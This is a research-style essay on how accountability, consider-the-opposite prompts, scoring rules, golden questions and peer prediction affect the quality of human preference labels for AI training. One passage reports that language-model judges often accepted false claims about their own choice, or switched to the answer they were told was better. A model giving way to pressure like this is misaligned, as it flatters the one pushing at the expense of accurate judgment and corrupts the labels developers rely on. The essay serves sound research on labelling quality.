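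Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing reasons written under process accountability, where forecasters were scored on their reasons, compared with 8.2% under outcome accountability. Yet the changes improved readers' accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, and the process-accountable group's own forecasts were less accurate. A labelling project that grades raters' comments could likewise get more persuasive comments without getting better labels.

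Outcome accountability requires a known outcome, which most labelling tasks lack. A project could hold raters accountable for their results on items with known answers and for their reasoning on the rest. In the tournament, when the researchers compared individuals, those held accountable for both did about as well as those held accountable only for outcomes, so combining the two may not reduce accuracy much.

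Both kinds of accountability can also go wrong in an organisation. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss intelligence analysts, whose forecasts are often hard to check. They warn that process accountability can become a ritual for impressing superiors, and that managers judged on outcomes can raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions. A rater who can choose her own items could likewise raise her score by picking easy ones.

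### Agreement checks and comment boxes

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability bring no benefit. In the helpful form, people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. They should also learn about the audience before they see the evidence, according to the experiment by Tetlock and Kim. The audience's aims matter too. Chang and colleagues point out that forecasters accountable to people who rewarded humour would have reason to be funny instead of accurate.

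Employers often check raters by comparing their choices with those of the employer's own researchers. In its early work on summaries, for example, OpenAI used agreement with its researchers as a measure of label quality. This check fails one of the conditions above, because raters can learn their audience's views. They learn some of what the researchers want from the guidelines and more from any correction.

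It is useful for raters to move towards the researchers' views when those views are sound. If the researchers reliably prefer answers that admit uncertainty, a rater who copies them will reward fewer overconfident answers. But if the researchers also like a confident tone, she will copy that preference too, and her higher agreement with them will look like better work. Conformity would also make raters' errors less independent, so a majority vote would remove fewer of them.

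*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability can also encourage professionals to emphasise information that is acceptable to those they answer to, even if it is not the most accurate. It is less clear how strongly this applies to quick labels. In the 1989 experiment, people who gave an opinion before writing their thoughts did not shift towards the audience's views. However, they expected one conversation with a stranger, whereas a rater may face the same employer's checks for months.

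Users can be a known audience too. A prompt often reveals what the user hopes to hear, so a rater responsible for the user's satisfaction can easily work out which answer will please. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same risk for analysts who serve politicians. An agency that judges analysts by customer satisfaction may subtly signal that they should engage in "sycophantic attitude shifting". Developers therefore have reason to distinguish an answer that pleases the user from one that the rater could defend to an informed third party.

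Comment boxes may work less well if raters fill them in after choosing a grade. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference project, raters pick a grade and write a short reason for it. If they write the reason second, they are in much the same position as the people in the 1989 study who marked their opinions first. Those people also knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, but they still wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts after committing.

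A rater who expects to write a comment could read more carefully. The 1989 experiment doesn't rule this out, because it did not measure how well people formed the opinions they marked first. But writing the comment after choosing can't improve the choice unless the rater goes back and changes it. The comment may also be poor evidence of why she made that choice.

### Reasons for an answer the rater rejected

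In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. The experiment adapts research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that they were given something other than what they picked. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Half of the comparisons were followed by a new page that showed only one of the two answers, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, the answer was secretly the one the worker had rejected.

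Workers pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers reported none of their four swaps. Their written reasons varied:

| Reason given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the rejected answer now on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |
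| Said that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |

In about a fifth of cases, workers defended the answer they had rejected. For example, one worker chose an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because the name comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the worker praised that answer as specific and accurate.

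Some workers gave reasons that matched their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it but didn't report the swap. Some may have been suspicious but reluctant to object, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models classified the reasons, with manual checks, so the share of reasons in each category is less certain than the number of workers who openly objected.

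The experiment shows that a plausible comment does not prove that the rater had that reason when choosing, or even that she chose the answer it praises. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because workers made them before the swap. It also didn't vary accountability, since no group expected to discuss their written reasons with an informed reviewer. A swap would be much easier to notice in labelling software that keeps both answers on the screen.

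Wu ran a related test on 15 language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly and falsely stated that the model had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

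The second condition resembles accountability to an audience with known views. Replacing human raters with these models would therefore not remove conformity, at least where the model learns which answer the developer prefers.

#### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the damage reversed labels cause by training two small reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The main measure was the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a separate set of unaltered pairs. The margin fell by half in the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger model when about 33% were.

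The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. If raters prefer answer A with probability P, and someone then reverses a share s of the labels at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes:

P′ = P(1 − s) + (1 − P)s = s + (1 − 2s)P

Reversing a share s of the labels multiplies the score gap between two nearly equal answers by about 1 − 2s. Reversing 25% of labels halves the gap, and reversing 50% removes it. Below 50%, the better answer still has the higher expected score, so results on a test that measures only which answer scores higher may barely change. Wu found this pattern in the smaller model, whose accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

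When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all of the useful signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Tone or comfort may most easily decide the choice in close comparisons, so the average error rate could understate the harm from these influences.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on unaltered labels served as the standard. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, although the faulty reward model gave them higher scores as the number of candidates grew. It also tended to give longer answers higher scores.

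This test concerns random errors, not a bias that raters share. The human experiment also does not show that real labels contain errors at these rates. Accountability might reduce careless errors without affecting a shared preference for confident answers, so a developer would need to measure the two separately.

### A labelling step with an unknown reviewer

A labelling project could meet the conditions for helpful accountability with the following procedure:

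1. Before the answers appear, the rater learns that a reviewer may ask her to explain her choice in a recorded call. The reviewer knows the subject and cares about accuracy, but the rater does not learn the reviewer's opinions.
2. The rater reads both answers and makes short notes before she can select either one. She identifies the claims that matter most to the user's question, how well the evidence supports them and whether any comfort or praise is warranted. She might also list reasons against her first impression.
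3. She chooses an answer. She can change the label later without a penalty, including during the call.
4. The reviewer calls about a random sample of items, with both answers and the notes on the screen. The reviewer asks whether the reasons concern something relevant and does not reveal which answer he or she prefers.
5. The project changes reviewers regularly, so that raters cannot learn one person's taste. It also compares some labels with known answers, because persuasive reasons are not proof of good judgment.

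The calls need to take place. Ruscio held the promised discussions partly so that future participants who heard about the experiment would believe in them. The random sampling is a weak point, because Hoffmann and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when people had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. Their participants did not follow this whole procedure, so the notes and the unknown reviewer might improve accuracy, or might only slow labelling.

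The procedure's effect on preference labels is untested. A trial could randomly assign raters to work anonymously, to have their choices checked against the researchers', or to expect an unknown reviewer. All three groups would judge the same pairs of answers. Some pairs would set a confident wrong answer against a cautious correct one, and others would set an answer that offers unwarranted comfort against one that tactfully corrects the user. Adding pleasant but irrelevant paragraphs to some of the worse answers would show whether accountability makes raters more easily distracted.

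The trial would also need pairs in which the confident answer is correct and the comfort is warranted. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can change which errors people are willing to risk without improving their ability to tell good evidence from bad. A rater who dreads explaining why she trusted a confident but wrong answer could simply reject every confident answer. If the accountable group rejected confident answers more often, whether they were right or wrong, accountability would have made its raters more cautious but no better at judging.

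## Asking for reasons on the other side

In consider-the-opposite, judges think about why their first view might be wrong. The method needs no audience or answer key, so a developer could add it to a rater's screen as a single question. It has reduced bias in trivia tests and in judgments of evidence. It failed with lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases, and in some experiments people became more certain of their first view because they struggled to think of reasons against it.

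### Reasons for and against a trivia answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already favour. They gave volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct.

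In the first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions in this ordinary way. For the next ten, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes per question. Calibration improved markedly because the share of correct answers rose while average confidence fell. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people thought at least 90% likely to be right.

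The second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. Two hundred people first answered 30 ordinary questions. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down their reasons and then stated a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the second group became significantly better calibrated, and the improvement was smaller than in the first experiment. Writing a supporting reason also took time and effort but had no effect, probably because people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

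Writing one reason of each kind did not help significantly either. The opposing reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve. Asking raters to write one strength of each answer in a comment box might therefore do little.

Many people found it hard to argue against their own choice. In the group asked to do so, 11 of 66 people wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

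The first experiment also showed a limit of the method. People were more confident when they had stronger reasons for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.56), but the strength of their reasons against that answer, or for the other one, was almost unrelated to their confidence (0.00 and 0.03). Searching for opposing reasons seems to have lowered confidence in general, rather than mainly where those reasons were strong. A rater might similarly become warier of every answer without learning which ones are more likely to be wrong.

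### Later tests

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) report in *Option fixation* that other researchers had difficulty replicating the first experiment. They propose that people settle on the more familiar option and then look only for an explanation of why it is true. In their two experiments, people were less overconfident when they judged each option separately, as if it were the only one they had seen. A labelling project could copy this by asking raters how likely each answer is to be correct before they compare the two.

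*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports a more recent test, in which 241 people predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles. After each prediction, one group had to say which features of the profile counted against their prediction and why they would most likely be wrong. This group was more accurate and better calibrated than a control group, but its share of overconfident judgments was not significantly lower. People who bet on their predictions or had received feedback on their calibration also became more accurate, so some of the benefit may come simply from thinking harder.

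Participants found giving opposing reasons more mentally demanding than the other methods. They also rated their own confidence as less appropriate than the control group rated theirs, although it was better calibrated. Raters' opinions of a prompt for opposing reasons may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works.

The effect was smaller in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), where a favourable starting figure could inflate people's ratings of a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered ratings of the supplier's costs (d = 0.33) and people's stated likelihood of using it again (d = 0.31), but not ratings of its service. Both reductions are significant only on a one-sided test, which does not test whether the method raises ratings.

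### Considering the opposite or trying to be fair

People could also simply try harder to be unbiased. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this approach with having people consider the other side, in two experiments with 150 participants in total. One experiment was about how people evaluate new evidence on social issues, and the other was about how they test an impression of someone's personality. For example, a person who has heard that a stranger is outgoing may ask only about parties and friends, and so learn little that could correct the impression.

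In two experiments, some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is probably because the instruction to be fair doesn't tell people what to do differently, and most people think they are already being fair. Labelling guidelines that only ask raters to be objective have the same weakness.

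In the experiment on social issues mentioned earlier, people imagined that a study had found the opposite result. A rater could use a similar method to check an answer for sycophancy. Suppose a user argues that remote work makes people lazy, offers one anecdote as proof, and receives an answer that praises the argument as well supported. The rater imagines the same praise given to a user who argues, also from one anecdote, that remote work makes people productive. If the praise now seems undeserved, the original answer was probably sycophantic.

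The rater needs no special knowledge of remote work to do this. The question is harder to apply to responses that offer comfort, because a user who is grieving or afraid may not have taken a side for the rater to reverse. Nobody appears to have tested the question on preference raters.

### Why it might work

Researchers have several explanations for why considering the opposite reduces bias, and they lead to different predictions about a rater choosing between two answers.

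The most encouraging explanation is that the prompt brings new evidence to mind. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls people's estimates towards it. Experts were less influenced by the number after listing arguments against it, and the researchers think the arguments brought back knowledge that the number had made harder to recall. If so, a rater who remembers a relevant fact may reverse her choice, making the label more accurate.

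People may instead split the difference between their first view and the opposite one, as Axt and To explain in their review. Suppose a rater thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better. The opposite view would put it at 20%. If she gives that view a weight of w, her new estimate is:

(1 − w) × 0.80 + w × 0.20

With a weight of 0.25, the estimate falls from 80% to 65%. With any weight below one half, the estimate stays above 50% and she still chooses A. She might change her grade from "much better" to "slightly better", but that makes no difference if the developer keeps only wins and losses.

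In another experiment that Axt and To describe, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano more accurately when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them. A rater who must pick one of two answers cannot average them in this way.

A related explanation is that people simply feel less sure and move toward the middle of the scale. Raters would then declare more ties, or choose more randomly if the form does not allow them. Random choices would shrink the score gap between the answers without correcting a bias the raters share.

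People may also judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. A rater who quickly thinks of a fault in her favoured answer would become less attached to it, but one who struggles to think of a fault might conclude that it has none.

| Explanation | If the rater finds a serious fault in her favoured answer | If she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence comes to mind | She may switch | Her choice stays the same |
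| She splits the difference | Her preference weakens but does not reverse | Her preference may still weaken |
| She feels less sure | She is more likely to declare a tie or choose at random | The same may happen |
| She judges by ease | She moves towards the other answer if the fault came to mind easily | She becomes more attached to her first choice |

It is unclear which explanation is right, and more than one may be. The higher share of correct answers in the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues fits the new-evidence explanation. However, the link between confidence and opposing reasons was weak, which fits a general loss of certainty. Axt and To also describe research in which people judged data on whether traits such as riskiness predict success as a firefighter. Explaining a second possible relationship made their judgments more accurate, but only if that relationship was believable.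 The content of the alternative therefore seems to matter, and a prompt may do little if the rater finds the other answer absurd.

### Lawyers and sports forecasts

The method failed in a large test with professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win, then estimate their chance of achieving it. Before estimating, 212 of them had to say why they might fail.

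Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, while the lawyers as a whole achieved their goals in about 57% of cases. The most confident lawyers overestimated their chances the most. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% averaged 81% confidence but succeeded 63% of the time. Among lawyers who started out fairly confident, the two groups were overconfident to a similar degree.

Eighteen of the 212 lawyers declined to give any reason. The others usually began with the facts of the case or the judge and jury, and only 3% began with the skill, preparation or experience of a lawyer on either side. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the lawyers were too invested in their cases for a thinking exercise to change their views. The lawyers may also have overestimated their control over the outcome. Earlier experiments with simulated disputes had reduced bias by asking people about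 the weaknesses of their own side.

A paid rater who judges a stranger's conversation has little stake in either answer and may be more like the people in the simulated disputes. A user who rates advice about his own quarrel is closer to the lawyers. To explain why the supportive answer might be wrong, he would have to explain why he might be wrong himself.

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Hu and Simmons tested a more thorough way to make people consider alternatives. Across ten studies, people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some also gave a probability for every possible range of outcomes. For example, they divided 100% among eight ranges of points an American football team might score, from 6 or fewer to 43 or more. Participants then rated their confidence in their original prediction.

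The researchers expected this step to reduce overconfidence, as earlier experiments had suggested, but it usually made people slightly more overconfident. The earlier experiments had measured confidence differently in the groups they compared. In one study of football scores, predictions came within five points of the true score 38% of the time, but people on average estimated the chance of this at 60.5%. Those who had spelled out the probabilities gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction.

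Most people gave a large share of the probability to ranges near their own guess. After marking the other outcomes as unlikely, they seem to have become surer of that guess. Simply ticking the possible ranges slightly lowered confidence ratings in one study but had no significant effect in two others. Hu and Simmons conclude that people may have to be persuaded that the alternatives are likelier than they thought. A labelling form that asks for the probability of every grade, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", could therefore entrench a rater's first impression.

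### When opposing reasons are hard to find

Asking for many opposing reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the outcome was, and those who knew it tried to answer as if they didn't.

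| Group | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48% |
| Learned the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the outcome, listed 2 thoughts | 54% |
| Learned the outcome, listed 10 thoughts | 68% |

Students asked to list ten thoughts averaged nearly nine but found the task hard. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. Listing two thoughts was easier but did not significantly reduce the bias compared with listing none.

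The feeling of effort may be enough to increase hindsight bias. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that listing 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

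These experiments were about past events, and participants did not compare two texts, but the results still suggest two precautions for a labelling form. The form should ask for one strong reason instead of a fixed list of many. It should also let raters answer "I don't know enough to tell", so that they don't mistake their ignorance for a sign that the answer is sound.

### One question, two answers

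Suppose a user asks how long savings will take to double at 7% annual interest, with the interest left in the account. Answer A states confidently that it will take exactly 14.3 years, because 100 divided by 7 is 14.3. Answer B says it will probably take a little over ten years, assuming the rate does not change.

Answer B is correct. Answer A leaves out compound interest. With compounding, savings of $1,000 grow to about $1,967 after ten years and pass $2,000 a few months later. Before choosing, the rater has to write the strongest reason why each answer might be wrong.

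A rater who understands compound interest may be about to choose A because it is exact and shows its working. The prompt makes her look for a fault, and she notices the missing interest. The only objection she can write against B is that the rate might change, a caveat B already includes. She chooses B, as the new-evidence explanation predicts.

Another rater does not know how compound interest works. He checks the division in A, finds it correct and can't think of an objection. B is easier to criticise, because it says "probably" and names an assumption that might fail. If he judges by how easily objections come to mind, the prompt pushes him further towards A, the wrong answer. A's assertive wording adds to the problem, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers.

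The overall effect depends on how many raters the prompt moves in each direction. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters would choose A without the prompt. If the prompt helps 20 of them find the error in A, only 40 still choose A and the majority is right. If it helps only 5, and 5 others switch from B to A because B states an assumption, the total is still 60 and the prompt has added work without improving the labels.

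A project could help raters by giving them a calculator, a search engine, or objections to check. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares people who wrote three counter-arguments themselves with people who read three that the researchers provided. For preference labels, an expert could write the objections, but a persuasive objection to a correct answer could also mislead raters.

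The same prompt can also lead raters to undervalue a good answer. Suppose A now says confidently that the savings will double in about 10.2 years and shows the correct calculation, while B says that it might take around 14 years. The rater must still give a reason why A might be wrong, so if she finds no error, she may write that A sounds too sure or that banks can change their rates. She may then give that objection too much weight. To limit this, the form could let her write that she found no serious fault, and have her state whether each objection would change the answer to the user's question.

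Like the accountability trial, a trial of this prompt needs some pairs in which the confident answer is right. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests a similar method, in which AI judges criticise their first verdict and then judge again. Its test of confidence bias uses 500 examples in which a language model made the wrong answer more appealing and the correct one less so. If a trial used only pairs like these, a judge could get a perfect score by always choosing the less confident answer.

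Suppose the confident answer is right in half of a trial's pairs and wrong in the other half. Without the prompt, raters choose it 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so they are correct in 60% of all comparisons. If the prompt lowers the 80% to 65% and the 60% to 45%, raters choose fewer confident wrong answers but are still correct 60% of the time. If it instead lowers them to 78% and 40%, raters are correct 69% of the time, which would be evidence that the prompt helps them find errors.

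## Paying raters for accuracy

Paying raters more when they are right could make them report their beliefs honestly, and could also make them think harder before forming those beliefs. Economists have payment formulas under which an honest report earns the most on average, but people who see the details of the formulas often misreport their beliefs. Higher pay makes people work longer, though in one large experiment it barely reduced their biases. Any bonus for accuracy also requires a way to decide which label is right. Where no answer key exists, paying raters for agreeing with one another can reward the errors they share.

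### Why the Brier rule rewards honesty

Suppose a rater states the probability that an answer is factually correct, and a specialist later checks it. Under the Brier rule, she loses money in proportion to the square of her error. If she reports a probability of r, she loses (1 − r)² when the answer is correct and r² when it is wrong. (This is half the score that Chang and colleagues used in their forecasting tournament, where the errors for both outcomes counted.) If she really believes the probability is p, she expects to lose:

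p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the term (r − p)², which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she expects to lose least by reporting what she believes. If p is 0.6, her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 when she reports 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 when she reports 0.9. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) calls a rule strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one.

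Simpler formulas can reward exaggeration. If a rater believes an event has a 0.6 probability, and her penalty is the absolute difference between her report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), she would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1.

An honest report can still be wrong. Suppose a confident tone convinces a rater that an answer is 80% likely to be correct, when answers of that kind are correct 40% of the time. Under a quadratic scoring rule, she reports 0.8 in good faith and expects to lose 0.16, but her average loss is (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.24 = 0.40. Her mistake increases her loss, but she has no reason to change her report unless she learns of the mistake from her scores.

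### How people respond to scoring rules

The derivation assumes that raters care only about their average pay. A rater who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because this narrows the gap between the best and worst payments. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) presents a rule designed to avoid this problem. A better score gives the rater a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, so the honest report is best for anyone who wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

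Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people actually report honestly under this rule. They told students the probability that a red urn, rather than a blue one, had been drawn, and then asked the students for that same probability. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true probability of red was 80%, the options included these:

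| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who thinks the urn is 80% likely to be red but reports 70% loses 5 points if it is red and gains 15 if it is blue. The expected loss is one point, so the penalty for a slightly dishonest report is very small.

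All the students heard that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payoffs, and those who saw the exact chances were the least honest:

| Information about payoffs | Reports that differed from the known probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond the advice to be honest | 21.7% |
| A short description of how the rule works | 24.5% |
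| Exact chances, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| Exact chances | 41.5% |

In the group given exact chances but no calculator, false reports tended to move towards 50%. Another group started without the payoff details but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also tested a plain quadratic rule like Brier's, and again people gave more false reports when they saw the payoffs (39.2%, compared with 25.6%). *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the shift towards 50%.

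In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon tested the binarized rule and another incentive scheme on online workers, who are more like many preference raters. They compared both schemes with asking people what they thought, for no extra pay. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, neither scheme made reports more accurate on average, and both took longer. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than asking without extra pay, even among people who were good with numbers.

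Understating 80% confidence as 70% doesn't change which answer a rater picks, but it matters if the developer trains on the probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the answers falls from 1.39 to 0.85, whether the rater favoured one for its accuracy or its tone. A project that pays by a scoring rule would probably do better to describe the rule briefly and tell raters that honesty pays best than to show them a table of payoffs.

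### A bonus worth a month's income

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people think better when more money is at stake. They randomly offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

The tasks covered four well-known biases. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, when it costs 5. Others required people to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women, a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure. In a third task, people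 chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The disease and card problems each appeared in both an abstract and a more familiar form.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, familiar | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
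| Card rule, familiar | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the tempting questions was statistically significant. On the remaining task, which tested anchoring, people spent 24% longer, but an irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as much. The results don't rule out a moderate benefit on at least one other task, the familiar rare-event problem, where the improvement could have been as large as 18 points. Still, 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that performance would be about a quarter higher with the large bonus than with the small one.

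Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Within each payment group, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The tempting questions are an exception because anyone who doubts the first answer can easily disprove it. For example, a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 shillings together.

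A rater may be confidently wrong on either kind of problem. If she could find the error with a quick calculation or search, a bonus might persuade her to check. The rater in the earlier savings example, who did not understand compound interest, would only repeat his division, which was the wrong method. He might become surer of the wrong answer after finding the arithmetic correct. The students in Nairobi were about equally confident in their answers whichever bonus they could win.

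### Golden questions in a labelling task

Raters may also make mistakes because they hardly read the answers, and payment is more likely to help with this. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested a common check for this. Each of 90 online workers saw nine pairs of AI answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

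For 45 of the workers, the two golden questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same questions included an instruction to pick a particular answer, as attention checks in surveys do. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the seven remaining pairs, counting a choice as accurate if it matched the dataset's existing label.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of workers who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
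|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic golden questions separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better. The difference is small. Over seven pairs, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one pair per worker, and a gap of 7 points is about half a pair. Liu and colleagues also take the wider gap as a sign that realistic questions influence workers' behaviour more. The experiment can't show this because every worker could earn the bonus, and measuring the effect of the payment would require a group with no bonus.

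Two questions are also too few to judge an individual, because a worker who picks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. If a project used ten golden questions and required at least eight correct answers, someone guessing at random would pass about 5% of the time and a worker with 92% accuracy about 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

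Adding golden questions helps less than statistics alone would suggest, because as the test becomes more precise, a worker can reduce her effort until she is just above the pass mark and still be likely to earn the bonus. In one mathematical model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 10 questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

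The experiment did not test whether the bonus reduces a bias that raters share. The golden questions were the pairs about which a reward model was most certain, and the other pairs came from those where a reward model strongly agreed with the existing human label. This selection left out most of the pairs in which a pleasing style might have led raters and the reward model to different answers. If both favoured the same style, the golden answers could contain that bias.

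Greater effort can make a shared bias more visible in the data. In one version of the model, a worker either pays full attention to an item and chooses as other attentive workers would, or picks at random between two answers. Suppose attentive workers choose a confident false answer 70% of the time. A worker who pays attention to half the items will choose it 60% of the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%). If a bonus makes her attend to every item, she will choose it 70% of the time, so her labels will be less accurate even though she is working more carefully.

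### Paying raters for matching one another

When no answer key exists, a project can pay raters according to how their labels relate to other raters' labels. Economists call this peer prediction. Its simplest form, output agreement, pays a rater whenever her label matches that of another rater chosen at random.

Suppose raters earn $1 each time their label matches a colleague's, and 70% of them favour a confident false answer while 30% favour a cautious correct one. A rater who recognises the error has a 30% chance of a match if she labels honestly and a 70% chance if she joins the majority, so she earns 40 cents less per item, on average, by being honest. Checks on agreement can already put social pressure on raters to conform, and paying for matches adds a financial incentive.

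*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) compares several schemes meant to remove this reward for popular labels. One of them, the peer truth serum, divides the payment for a match by how common the label is, so matching on a rare label pays more. If raters choose the confident answer 70% of the time over a whole batch, a match on that answer pays 1/0.7, or 1.43, and a match on the cautious one pays 1/0.3, or 3.33.

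If a rater notices a flaw in the confident answer, her colleagues are more likely than usual to have noticed it too. If this raises the chance that a colleague chose the cautious answer from 30% to 40%, labelling honestly earns her 0.4 × 3.33 = 1.33 on average, while joining the majority earns 0.6 × 1.43 = 0.86. If every match paid the same, she would still earn more by joining the majority.

Under correlated agreement, a rater gains a point if her label matches a colleague's label on the same item, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's label on a different item. A rater who always gives the most common label matches equally often in both cases, so she earns nothing on average.

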